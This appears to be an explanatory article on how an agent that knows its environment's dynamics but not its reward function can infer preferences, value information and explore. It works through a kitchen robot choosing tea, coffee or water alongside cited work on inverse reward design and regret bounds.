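# Reward uncertainty and value inference when an agent knows how its environment responds

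## An agent that knows how its world responds but not what is wanted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, meaning anything that makes decisions, can collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent might be a chess program, a kitchen robot or a language model writing a reply. Researchers usually describe its situation as a Markov decision process. A *state* describes how things stand at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in that state. The *transition function*, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. The *reward function* gives a number for how good each state or action is, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of those numbers. When a task has no natural end, later rewards usually count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present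 state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still matters.

In the usual version of the problem, the agent starts out knowing neither the transition function nor the reward function. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *Reinforcement Learning Problem* gives a small example with six states and four actions. The agent knows only which states and actions exist, and has to learn by trial where each action leads and what reward it brings.

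An agent can have the transition function and still lack the reward function. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), retells the story of King Midas, who asks a genie to make everything he touches turn to gold. The genie grants the wish, and the king's food, water and daughter turn to gold. The magic worked as intended, but the genie was mistaken about the king's preferences.

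A kitchen robot gives a version small enough to calculate with. It can make tea, make coffee or bring water, and each action reliably produces the drink. The person it serves wants either tea or coffee, and the robot doesn't know which. The wrong hot drink is bad, while water is mildly welcome in either case:

| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if the person wants tea | 10 | −10 | 3 |
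| Reward if the person wants coffee | −10 | 10 | 3 |

Each row is a candidate reward function. The robot knows everything in the table except which row is the true one.

A *policy* is a rule for which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Once the transition function is fixed, every policy has an *occupancy measure*: how often, on average, the policy visits each pair of state and action. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs*, study tasks that come in separate episodes, and they define the occupancy measure q(s, a) as the probability of visiting state s and taking action a there within one episode. The expected total reward of a policy is then a weighted sum over all the pairs:

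expected total reward = Σ q(s, a) · R(s, a)

The occupancy q depends only on the policy and the transition function, not on the reward function R. So an agent that knows its dynamics can work out q for any policy before it has any evidence about the reward. A robot that tosses a fair coin between tea and coffee has an occupancy of 0.5 for tea, 0.5 for coffee and 0 for water, whichever drink the person wants.

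Li and colleagues assume a known transition function so that they can study the difficulty of unknown losses by itself. They use losses, where lower is better, instead of rewards. The problem is still hard because the learner sees losses only along the path it took, and a bad estimate for one state-action pair carries over into estimates of how good other states are.

### Where an agent can know the dynamics

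Knowing the dynamics means having the right probabilities, and it doesn't require that the outcomes be certain. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty cans. If it goes searching with a high battery, the battery stays high with some probability α and otherwise drops to low. A robot with the correct α knows this part of its dynamics, although it can't predict any single search. (The chapter itself uses "dynamics" for transitions and rewards together. The narrower sense, transitions only, is the useful one for an agent that is sure about the first and unsure about the second.)

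Knowing the dynamics also doesn't make a task easy. The same chapter gives the example of someone who knows exactly how a Rubik's cube works but still can't solve it. More thinking would help there, because the difficulty is computational, but the kitchen robot can't work out just by thinking more whether the person wants tea.

Board games are the clearest case of an agent knowing how its world responds. AlphaZero's developers gave it the complete rules of chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) explains that the program used them to simulate the position after a sequence of moves, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. The rules determine the position that follows any move, though not which move an opponent will pick. AlphaZero's successor, DeepMind's MuZero, wasn't given the rules. It learned a model that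 predicted the quantities relevant to planning, and *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that it matched AlphaZero at all three games. So an agent that isn't given its environment's dynamics can sometimes learn them well enough to plan.

Chess is unusual, though, because the reward is also known. Van Roy defines it as 1 for a winning state, −1 for a losing state and 0 for every other state. In richer settings, he argues, the reward is difficult and perhaps impossible to specify fully, if only because nobody can assign a number to each of an unlimited number of states.

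An agent can work out what its actions will do from a simulator it can run freely or from the map of a small grid world, just as it can from the rules of a game. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a grid with a rug in it. The robot knows from the map where each step leads, but it is uncertain about three weights: how much the person cares about keeping off the rug, not getting it dirty, and reaching the goal.

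Text generation also fits this description. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, define the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action as the choice of the next token from a fixed vocabulary, and the next state as the old text with the new token added to the end. If the text is "the cat sat on the" and the model chooses "mat", the next state must be "the cat sat on the mat". *Hista and Numca* (2026) therefore gives such transitions a probability of exactly 1. It also sets the reward at zero until the text is finished, when the whole text receives a score. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat the entire response as a single action for the older style of training on preferences, and the transition is just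 as certain there.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward function to people's preferences between responses, so the score at the end of a response is an estimate. The dynamics are exact, but only because the state consists of the text and excludes what a reader does after reading it.

That limit starts to matter once the model holds a conversation or uses tools. Zhang and colleagues contrast a single response with the longer tasks of a language-model agent, where search results and user messages arrive between actions, the environment changes in uncertain ways, and the agent observes only part of it. *EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) represents the history of such a task as a sequence of actions and observations. After each action, the environment returns an observation, such as a tool's output or a user's reply, and both are appended to the history.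 Appending is still deterministic, but the model no longer chooses everything that gets appended, since a tool may return an error or a user may change the request.

Xu and colleagues trained models to generate the environment's replies during practice, so that the models would learn how tools and users tend to respond. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 32.9 across three groups of agent benchmarks, compared with 28.5 for the base model. The comparison doesn't isolate the accuracy of the imagined replies, because the training also gave the model practice at the tasks. An agent that imagines its tools' outputs is still only estimating how its environment responds, whereas AlphaZero knew the rules of chess.

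### Beliefs about the reward

An agent that doesn't know the reward function can still hold probabilities over the candidates. Its *prior* is the set of probabilities it starts with, and its *posterior* is the set it holds after taking some evidence into account. Bayes' rule connects them. For a candidate reward function R and a piece of evidence E:

P(R | E) = P(E | R) · P(R) / Σ P(E | R′) · P(R′)

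P(R) is the prior for R, and P(E | R) is the probability of seeing this evidence if R were the true reward function. The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates R′ and makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. Evidence that is equally likely under every candidate does not change the agent's beliefs.

The kitchen robot begins with a prior of 0.6 that the person wants tea and 0.4 that the person wants coffee. There is more to decide about the form of the prior when there are many states. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir start with a Markov decision process that lacks a reward function and put a prior over the possible reward functions. They suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior (which favours rewards close to zero) when most states probably matter little, and a Beta prior, with peaks at the low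 and high ends, for planning tasks in which a few states are goals. The denominator in Bayes' rule is hard to compute because it sums over so many candidates, and their method avoids it by using only the ratio between the probabilities of two candidates.

An agent can learn about the reward from a signal it receives when it visits a state, from an answer to a question, or from what people do. If the robot serves tea and receives a score of 10, it knows which row of the table is correct. If it brings water, it receives 3 and learns nothing, because both rows have a 3 for water. Exploration methods address how to conduct such trials. Asking can be much less harmful than trying. Van Roy remarks that the genie could have asked Midas "are you really sure? even food?" before doing much damage. How much an answer is worth to an agent that is about to act, called its value of information, depends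 on what the agent would otherwise have done.

People's behaviour is evidence of what they want, even when they don't intend it to be. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Jeon and colleagues list many kinds of usable behaviour, including demonstrating a task, pushing a robot's arm to a better position, and switching the robot off. Even shoes lined up at the front door are evidence, since somebody made the effort to arrange them. They propose treating each behaviour as a choice from a set of options. The options can be explicit, as when the robot asks "tea or coffee?", or implicit, as when a person switches the robot off but could have let it carry on. In the second case, the robot should conclude that stopping was probably better than whatever it was about to do.

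### From rewards to choices

Bayes' rule needs P(E | R), and for a human choice that means a model of how people choose when their reward function is R. If people always picked the better option, each choice would rule out every reward function that ranks the options the other way. People slip, though, and one slip would then eliminate the truth for good. The *logistic choice model* allows for this. It assumes that a person picks the better option more often, the more so the larger the difference in reward:

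P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(a) − R(b))))

The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they pick either option with equal probability, and as β grows their modelled choices approach those of a person who never errs. Van Roy calls this formula the logit choice model, Rafailov and colleagues call it the Bradley–Terry model, and Jeon and colleagues describe the person as Boltzmann-rational. Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using it. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best reward on average, the distribution that assumes nothing further (the one with maximum entropy) has this exponential form. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

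The kitchen robot example uses β = ln 4 / 20, or about 0.069. This value is small because the rewards are large, with the right hot drink worth 20 more than the wrong one. The exponent is therefore −ln 4, so the person names the drink they want with probability 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80%.

Now the robot asks "tea or coffee?" and the person answers "tea". That answer has probability 0.8 if they want tea and 0.2 if they want coffee. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that they want tea is 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56, about 0.86. If they had answered "coffee", it would be 0.12 / 0.44, about 0.27. A second "tea" would raise 0.86 to 0.96 if the person's slips are independent. If the person always misspeaks in the same way, the second answer adds no information, but a robot that assumes independence would still raise its estimate.

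With more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to exp(βR). Offered all three drinks, a person who wants tea picks tea 54% of the time, water 33% and coffee 13%. The options therefore affect what the robot can learn from a choice. Suppose the robot sees the person take water. If all three drinks were on the counter, the robot learns nothing about which hot drink the person prefers, since tea and coffee drinkers both take water 33% of the time. But if the coffee had run out, a tea drinker would take water 38% of the time and a coffee drinker 71%, so the probability that the person prefers tea falls from 0.6 to about 0.45. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options are implicit, the robot has to guess what the person was choosing between, and a wrong guess can make the inference wrong.

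The person's answer is also a user's reply, which the language-model agent did not know how to predict. The kitchen robot can use its choice model to predict the answer. Before asking, it can calculate that it will hear "tea" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and how that probability would change if it were sure of the person's taste. These predictions depend on β being right. A robot that doesn't know how reliably people answer is uncertain about part of its dynamics as well as the reward.

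## When doubt about the reward changes what the agent does

Suppose the kitchen robot has to bring one drink now, with no chance to ask and nothing to serve afterwards. It gives tea a probability of 0.6. Tea has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, coffee has −2 and water has 3, so the robot brings water.

Those three numbers make up the *mean reward*, the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by the agent's probability for each. A second robot, certain that tea is worth 2, coffee −2 and water 3, would also bring water, so an observer couldn't tell the two robots apart. The first robot brings water only because water has the highest average, even if the choice looks cautious. If it gave tea a probability of 0.7, tea would average 4, and the robot would serve it despite a 30% chance of bringing the wrong hot drink.

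### Why the mean reward is enough

The same holds for tasks with many states and steps. A policy's expected total reward is Σ q(s, a) · R(s, a), where the occupancy q depends only on the policy and the transition function. Averaging over the agent's beliefs gives:

Σ P(R) · [Σ q(s, a) · R(s, a)] = Σ q(s, a) · R̄(s, a)

The outer sum on the left runs over the candidate reward functions, and R̄ is the mean reward. The left side is how well the policy does on average across the candidates, and the right side is how well it would do if the mean reward were the true one. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the policy that is best for the mean reward is also best for an agent that is unsure of the reward.

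Ramachandran and Amir prove this for tasks that go on indefinitely, with later rewards counting for less. They write the values of a policy from each starting state as (I − γT)⁻¹R, where T is the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, γ is the discount on later rewards and I is the identity matrix. Each row of the inverse matrix gives the discounted time the policy spends in each state, which is the occupancy measure again. They then consider the agent's loss, the gap between what it gets and what it would have got if it had known the true reward. The agent's choice of policy doesn't affect what it would have got with that knowledge, so maximising expected reward also minimises expected loss.

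Their theorem is stated more broadly, for any p-norm, a family of ways to combine the losses from different starting states into one number. The proof works for p = 1, which adds up the losses. For larger p the claim can fail because those norms aren't linear, so a policy that makes all its mistakes under the same reward function can beat the policy that is best for the mean reward.

The result saves a lot of computation, since the agent can solve one ordinary planning problem instead of evaluating every policy against every candidate reward. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this in practice. Its algorithm queries an expert about the reward, updates a Bayesian model of the reward, and passes the model's mean estimate to a standard reinforcement learning method.

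### What the proof takes for granted

The proof has three premises: the agent knows the transitions, no further evidence will reach it, and it maximises expected reward.

Planning with the average doesn't work when the transition probabilities are unknown. Suppose each cup from a coffee machine is worth 1, and the probability that the machine breaks for good after each cup is either 0.5 or 0.1, with both equally likely. The machine makes 2 cups on average in the first case and 10 in the second, so the agent should expect 6. An agent that plans with the average breakdown probability of 0.3 expects only 3.3 cups, and it would wrongly swap the machine for something worth 4. The expected total is proportional to the reward per cup but not to the breakdown probability. Ramachandran and Amir's formula shows the same difference, with R outside the inverse and T inside it.

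If the agent will see more evidence, it can make its later actions depend on that evidence. The evidence depends on the true reward function, so the agent's occupancy q then depends on it too. A robot that asks and gets a reliable answer will serve tea if the person wants tea and coffee if they want coffee. No single q describes both cases, so we can no longer take q outside the average.

An agent can also care about something other than the expected reward, such as how badly things could turn out. It can then prefer one policy over another with the same expected reward, and the spread of its beliefs about the reward affects its choice even if it will never learn anything more.

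### Uncertainty and expected information gain

An agent that doesn't expect any observation to change its beliefs acts as though the weighted average of its candidate utility functions were its actual one, however uncertain it is. ("Utility function" here serves as the reward function.) Michael Cohen makes this point in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a post that the AI Alignment Forum dates to 2023. He argues that many people are therefore slightly wrong to expect an agent that is unsure of its goals to act carefully until it knows more. Cohen suggests that the quantity they have in mind is *expected information gain*, or how far the agent expects its beliefs to move.

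He measures the movement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the present beliefs P to the later beliefs P′:

information gain = Σ P′(R) · log₂(P′(R) / P(R))

The agent averages this gain over everything it might observe. Suppose the person's answers are 80% reliable. If the person answers "tea", the robot's probability for tea rises from 0.6 to 0.86, a gain of 0.23 bits. The less expected answer, "coffee", moves the probability further, to 0.27, a gain of 0.32 bits. Weighting these gains by the probability of each answer (0.56 and 0.44) gives an expected gain of about 0.27 bits.

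Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that he talks about utility uncertainty because that is what changes in the code, where a distribution replaces a single reward function. He agreed that the change matters only while the agent still has something to learn about the utility function. So he and Cohen disagreed about which term to use, not about how the agent would behave.

In another exchange under *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, one commenter doubted that the agent would become more careful unless it also had a deeper goal of discovering its utility function. The reply was that it needs no such goal. The agent can imagine that someone draws a utility function from its prior and scores the agent on that function. Finding out which function was drawn would raise its expected score, so it already has a reason to learn.

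Doubt about the reward can make an agent more careful or less. Suppose the robot can't ask, but it will serve the same person twice and will see the reward after each drink. Serving water both times brings 6. If it serves tea first, it expects only 2 from that drink, but it then knows which row of the table is true and gets 10 from the next, for a total of 12. It therefore accepts a 40% risk of serving the wrong hot drink in order to learn, whereas it would have served water if there were only one drink to serve. An agent has a reason to hold back when it can learn before it acts without giving up much reward, but when acting is the only way to learn, the same reasoning can make it bolder.

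### What a piece of evidence is worth

The *value of information* is how much better the agent expects to do if it can see a piece of evidence before it decides. For evidence E:

value of information = Σ P(E) · (best expected reward after seeing E) − (best expected reward without it)

Without evidence, the robot brings water and gets a reward of 3. With a perfect answer, it always brings the right hot drink and gets 10, so the answer is worth 7.

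If the answer is 80% reliable, the robot hears "tea" with probability 0.56. Tea then has an expected reward of 10 × (0.857 − 0.143) = 7.14, so the robot serves it. The robot hears "coffee" with probability 0.44, and coffee then has an expected reward of 4.55, which is also higher than water's. Its overall expected reward is 0.56 × 7.14 + 0.44 × 4.55 = 6, so the answer is worth 3. If the person answered by tossing a coin, the robot's beliefs wouldn't change, and it would still bring water.

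The table also shows what happens if the robot can ask two or three times before serving the drink, assuming the person's slips are independent.

| Evidence before acting | Expected reward | Value of the evidence | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin-flip answer | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One 80% answer | 6 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Two 80% answers | 6.96 | 3.96 | 0.45 |
| Three 80% answers | 7.92 | 4.92 | 0.57 |
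| A perfect answer | 10 | 7 | 0.97 |

The value of information isn't proportional to its amount. The third answer gives less information than the second (0.13 bits against 0.18) but adds the same 0.96 to the expected reward. Some information has no value. Suppose the person's answers are only 55% reliable. Hearing "tea" would raise the robot's probability for tea from 0.6 to 0.647, but tea is better than water only above 0.65. Hearing "coffee" would lower it to 0.55, where water is still best. The robot expects to learn something, but it will bring water either way. Cohen's substitution therefore needs one more step, because expected information gain is necessary for doubt to matter but not sufficient. The evidence must also be able to change a decision.

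*Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies agents that must give up some return to observe rewards, and it estimates the value of a query by comparing an informed agent with an ignorant one. In another case of worthless information, the agent should never query the reward of a state that it can't avoid, or can avoid only with difficulty. If every policy visits a state equally often, that state's reward adds the same amount to each policy's return, so learning it can't help the agent choose between them.

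Good's theorem, named after the statistician I. J. Good, says that free evidence never has negative value to an agent that maximises expected reward. The agent can always ignore the evidence and act as it would have anyway, so seeing it can't lower its expected reward. But the agent calculates that expectation from its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how reliable the evidence is. Suppose the robot assumes the person's answers are 80% reliable, but the person is tossing a coin. The robot will serve tea half the time and coffee half the time, for an average reward of 0, when it could have had 3 by bringing water without asking. Shah raises a version of this worry in his replies to Cohen. He argues that no fact about the world determines how an agent should interpret its observations as evidence about a utility function, so its designers can't be sure they have chosen the right rule.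 He also thinks it is hard to write down a set of candidate utility functions that is guaranteed to include the true one.

Asking questions usually has a downside as well. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that compares the value of asking with that of acting, after subtracting a penalty for each. It values a question by the reward it expects from acting once it has the answer. It also counts the information it can get from acting, since the user may correct a wrong action and the assistant can then try again. This makes acting straight away more attractive when mistakes are easy to undo.

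### How information runs out

The robot's doubt has a size, which is the entropy of its beliefs:

entropy = −Σ P(R) · log₂ P(R)

For the prior of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. Expected information gain is how much the agent expects its entropy to fall. A single observation can raise entropy, as when the robot hears "tea" and then "coffee" and is back at 0.6. But entropy falls on average, and it can't go below zero. So the robot's expected gains can't total more than 0.97 bits, however many questions it asks. The first three answers account for 0.57 bits.

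The limit also applies in settings far more general than the kitchen. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, study an agent that starts out considering every environment a computer program could describe. It explores with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a cap. They give the agent a prior with finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and prove that its probability of exploring goes to zero. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) applies the same reasoning to an agent that explores by handing control to a mentor.

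These proofs concern the long run and don't show how soon learning stops. When Cohen wrote in his post that expected information gain goes to zero "pretty fast", Shah pointed out that the theorem Cohen cited gave no rate. Cohen answered that he believed the gains have a finite sum over all time, which would make them shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far. A finite sum forces the gains towards zero, but unless they shrink steadily, rare gains can still be larger than 1/t.

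An agent can also run out of information while still in doubt. If the person misspeaks in the same way every time, the first answer gives the robot 0.27 bits of information, and an average of 0.70 bits of doubt remains however often it asks again. A robot that heard "tea" stays 86% sure that the person wants tea and serves it from then on, with a 14% chance of being wrong every time. It plans with its mean reward, and its remaining doubt no longer affects what it does.

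Cohen concludes that an agent would need to know the true utility function well by the time it stops learning, and he suggests that the evidence might have to be enough to identify the best policy. Shah thinks this requirement is too strict. He writes that a household robot that never finds the ideal cleaning schedule is fine as long as it cleans somewhat regularly. How much the remaining doubt matters therefore depends on how harmful the agent's mistakes would be.

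### Planning over beliefs

The agent can't decide whether to ask from the value of a single answer alone, because it may be able to ask again. It also has to consider what it might believe later and what it would do then, which it can do by treating its beliefs as part of the state. The kitchen robot's state then includes its probability for tea, and asking is an action with a 56% chance of raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.86 and a 44% chance of lowering it to 0.27. The reward for serving a drink is the drink's mean reward under the robot's beliefs at the time.

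Researchers call this enlarged problem a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. The agent knows everything about it, including how its own beliefs will respond to evidence, so it can look for the best policy in the usual way. If asking costs c, the value of holding beliefs b is the larger of two amounts:

- act now: the highest mean reward of any drink under b
- ask: −c + Σ P(answer) · (value of the beliefs after that answer)

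Take c = 2, with no limit on the number of questions. The first answer is worth 3, so the robot should ask. If it hears "tea", it should serve tea, since another answer would add only 0.29. If it hears "coffee", serving coffee is worth 4.55, and one more answer would raise this to 6.36. That gain of 1.82 is less than c, so a robot that looks only one question ahead would stop. But if the second answer is "tea", the robot is back at 0.6 and could ask again instead of serving water. With that option included, asking the second question is worth 4.76, slightly more than the 4.55 from serving coffee immediately. The best policy is therefore to serve tea after one "tea" and to ask again after one "coffee". If the second answer is also "coffee", the robot serves coffee. Otherwise it starts again. This policy has an expected value of 4.10, compared with 4.00 for asking exactly once.

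The gain is small here, but looking only one question ahead can also make asking seem worthless when it isn't. One 55% reliable answer was worth nothing to the robot, but two together are worth about 0.22, because two "tea" answers in a row would raise tea's probability to 0.69, enough for the robot to switch from water to tea.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives an example in which the agent learns about the reward by going to look. A caterpillar hatches on a weed and knows where each move leads. There is a 10% chance that a neighbouring bush has better food, and going there reduces its reward by 5 units. If later rewards count for enough, the caterpillar should check the bush, then stay if the food is better or return to the weed for good if it isn't. If later rewards count for little, it should eat where it is. The best plan may therefore leave the agent permanently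 unaware of better food, because the expected gain from checking is smaller than the reward it would lose by making the trip.

This kind of planning needs no separate exploration bonus, because the plan already accounts for what the agent will be able to do with the information. Most practical agents can't plan this way because there are too many possible beliefs to consider. One common shortcut is to draw a single candidate at random from the posterior and act as if it were true. Ambrogioni (2021), in *Knowledge is Reward*, points out that such an agent can't learn to ask questions, consult a map or search the internet, because none of these help an agent that acts as if it already knows the answer. The kitchen robot would never ask. It would also never bring water, because water isn't the best drink in either row. It would serve tea 60% of the time and coffee 40%, for an expected reward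 of 0.4.

Another shortcut is to add a bonus for observations that are new or surprising. Lidayan and colleagues interpret such bonuses as corrections for agents that misjudge the value of information or of a place. A bonus that tracks neither value can mislead the agent. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for surprise may stay in front of a television that changes channels at random, since every picture is hard to predict, even though none of them helps it get reward. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus can't change which way of learning is best if it has the form γφ(h′) − φ(h), where h is the agent's whole history up to the previous step, h′ is the history one step later, and φ is a score for how desirable a history is. As long as φ stays bounded, successive bonuses cancel in the discounted total and leave only an amount fixed at the start. Ambrogioni instead rewards an agent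 for new information only to the extent that it raises the agent's expected reward, so random television pictures would bring no bonus.

### Caution without further evidence

An agent that expects to learn nothing can also be careful, but only if it stops maximising expected reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) take this approach in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat the reward function a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants, and they assume this function leads to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. In their example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for keeping to dirt paths instead of grass. Her training map has no lava. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot should be very unsure how she feels about lava.

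Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that maximised expected reward would ignore this uncertainty, since it would plan with the mean. Their robot instead samples reward functions from its posterior and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. They tested it on maps with 5% lava and counted how often it entered a lava cell. It avoided lava far more reliably than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when its sensors had no specific signal for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into known types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had to base its inference on the classifier's output, which made it harder to find a reward function that fitted the behaviour and to judge how uncertain to be about it.

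A robot that chooses the drink with the best worst case can change its choice when the same amount is subtracted from every reward in a row, even though the differences between drinks in that row stay the same. In the original kitchen table, tea and coffee each have a worst case of −10 and water has 3, so this cautious robot brings water. Subtracting the reward for tea from every entry in the same row makes tea 0 in both rows, coffee −20 and 20, and water −7 and 13. A robot that maximises expected reward still brings water, but the worst case is now 0 for tea and −7 for water, so the cautious robot brings tea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that such a robot needs a reference point to compare rewards against. Of the several they tried, the average behaviour on the training map worked best, which they attribute to how similar the training and test maps were.

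*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan, 2012) avoids this problem by using a criterion called minimax regret. The agent calculates how far each policy falls short of the best policy under each candidate reward function, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Tea and coffee can each fall short by as much as 20, but water by at most 7, so the robot brings water regardless of which drink serves as the zero point. The method also involves asking users for bounds on rewards, with questions chosen to shrink the largest shortfall.

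*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a milder form of caution, which favours actions whose reward varies little across the candidates. Suppose the kitchen robot subtracts a tenth of the variance from each drink's mean reward. After one "tea" answer, tea scores 7.14 − 4.90 = 2.24, so the robot still brings water. After two, tea scores 7.66 and the robot serves it. A robot that judges each drink by its worst reward across all the candidates would still bring water after a hundred "tea" answers, because an 80% reliable answer never completely rules out coffee, so the answers have no value to it. Using only candidates sampled from the posterior reduces this caution, since unlikely candidates are often missing from the sample. When the probability of tea is 96%, a sample of ten contains no coffee drinker about two times in three, so whether the robot is cautious depends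 partly on luck.

A risk-averse agent also avoids unfamiliar benefits along with unfamiliar dangers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava, if the designer had mentioned neither. They expect that the robot would make better use of its doubt by going back to the designer with questions.

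## Exploration when only the reward is unknown

Suppose the kitchen robot can't ask questions, but it brings the same person a drink every morning and sees the reward afterwards. If it always serves the drink with the highest mean reward, it brings water every morning, because serving water never changes its beliefs. The right hot drink would have been worth 10, so the robot loses 7 a day, or 700 over a hundred mornings. By serving tea once, it would have learned which row of the table is true. Tea has a 40% chance of being the wrong drink, which is worth 20 less than the right one, so finding out this way loses 8 on average.

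*Regret* is the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with following the best fixed policy from the start. Planning over beliefs minimizes expected regret but requires more computation than most agents can do, so researchers look for simpler exploration rules and prove bounds on regret. Both the rules and the bounds change when the agent already knows its transition function.

### What known transitions save

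An agent that knows its transitions still has to reach the states whose reward is uncertain, but it can plan the route instead of finding out by trial where its actions lead.

In a simple example, an agent must pass ten landings in a row to reach a room that may contain something valuable. Each landing has two doors, one that leads onward and one that ends the episode. An agent that picks doors by tossing a coin reaches the room once in 1,024 episodes on average. An agent that remembers which doors failed has a 50% chance of losing an episode at each new landing, so it loses about five before it reaches the room. An agent that knows where each door leads can reach the room in its first episode.

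Knowing the transition function reduces exploration even more when outcomes are uncertain. If the doors sometimes stick, an agent without the transition function has to try each one many times to estimate how often. An agent that has the probabilities can calculate its chance of reaching a given state before it sets out. It can also tell in advance which states it can't reach within an episode and which it could never leave. Without the transition function, an agent may learn that it can't leave a state only after entering it.

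The agent still doesn't know whether the room is worth the walk. If the room's mean reward is lower than the mean reward for staying near the start, an agent that plans with the mean will never look inside. It needs a rule that favors visiting places whose rewards are uncertain.

### Sampling or inflating the reward

*Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, uses the shortcut of acting on one candidate reward function at a time. When the agent knows the transitions, each episode has four steps:

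1. Draw one reward function at random from the posterior.
2. Use the known transition function to compute the best policy for that reward function.
3. Follow the policy until the episode ends.
4. Update the posterior with the rewards seen on the way.

The kitchen robot therefore serves tea or coffee on the first morning, and the reward it receives resolves its uncertainty. Its total expected regret is 9.6, however many mornings follow. This is slightly worse than starting with tea, but far better than serving water forever.

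If the robot gets only a hint, such as a smile that signals the right drink 80% of the time, it learns more gradually. Three independent smiles at tea lower its probability of drawing coffee from 0.4 to about 0.01, so the rule automatically reduces exploration as the robot's doubt shrinks.

The agent has to keep the same draw for the whole episode. Suppose it gives the room beyond the ten landings a 30% chance of being valuable. With one draw per episode, it sets out for the room in 30% of episodes and reaches it each time. If it made a new draw at every landing, it would need ten favourable draws in a row, which happens about six times in a million.

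*Optimistic planning* replaces the random draw with a deliberately high estimate. The agent takes its average reward so far for each state and action, adds a bonus that shrinks with more observations, and finds the best policy for these higher rewards. The bonus is often proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, so after a hundred visits it is a tenth of what it was after one. The kitchen robot's optimistic estimates are 10 for tea, 10 for coffee and 3 for water, so it tries tea or coffee and switches to the other if the first turns out to be wrong.

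A simple case shows why this works. Suppose the reward never changes, the agent sees it without noise, and each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Take 100 states with 4 actions each, episodes of 10 steps, and rewards between 0 and 1. The agent assumes that any action it hasn't tried in a given state has a reward of 1, so the predicted reward of its plan is at least as high as what the best policy earns. If the plan uses only actions the agent has already tried in those states, the prediction is exact and the plan is optimal. Otherwise the agent tries at least one of the 400 state-action pairs for the first time. This can happen in at most 400 episodes, and each loses at most 10, so total regret can't exceed 4,000 however long the agent runs.

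When the transitions are unknown, the agent has to be optimistic about where its actions lead as well as about the reward. In *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026), the learner keeps a set of transition functions consistent with what it has seen and plans with the most favourable one. If the plan earns less than expected, the reward may be lower than the learner estimated or the route may be less reliable. An agent that knows its transitions can attribute any lasting shortfall to the reward.

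Both exploration rules depend on mistakes being tolerable. If a cupboard holds unlabelled bottles, one of them containing cleaning fluid, and each bottle might be worth 10, an optimistic robot will eventually serve the cleaning fluid. Proofs about regret usually assume that the loss from any single step is bounded and that every episode starts afresh. A robot using optimistic planning or posterior sampling will never ask the person a question if asking brings no reward of its own.

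### How regret grows

Researchers usually state bounds on regret in terms of the number of states S, actions A, steps per episode H and episodes T. If the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, total regret can't exceed HT. The results below omit constant factors and, in most cases, logarithms. They can be compared at S = 100, A = 4, H = 10 and T = 10,000, where total regret can't exceed 100,000.

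Li and colleagues, in their paper on known transitions, credit Zimin and Neu (2013) with showing that a learner that sees only the losses along its own path can't guarantee regret below the order of √(HSAT), which is about 6,300 here. Zimin and Neu also gave an algorithm that reaches this order up to logarithmic factors.

The limit allows the losses to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, so a posterior over one fixed reward function wouldn't be enough. The algorithms for this case use follow-the-regularized-leader. Before each episode, the learner picks the occupancy measure that minimizes the total estimated loss so far plus a penalty for concentrating too heavily on a few actions. Li and colleagues' version also adds a guess at the coming losses. A good guess lowers the regret, and the worst-case regret keeps the same order even if the guess is bad.

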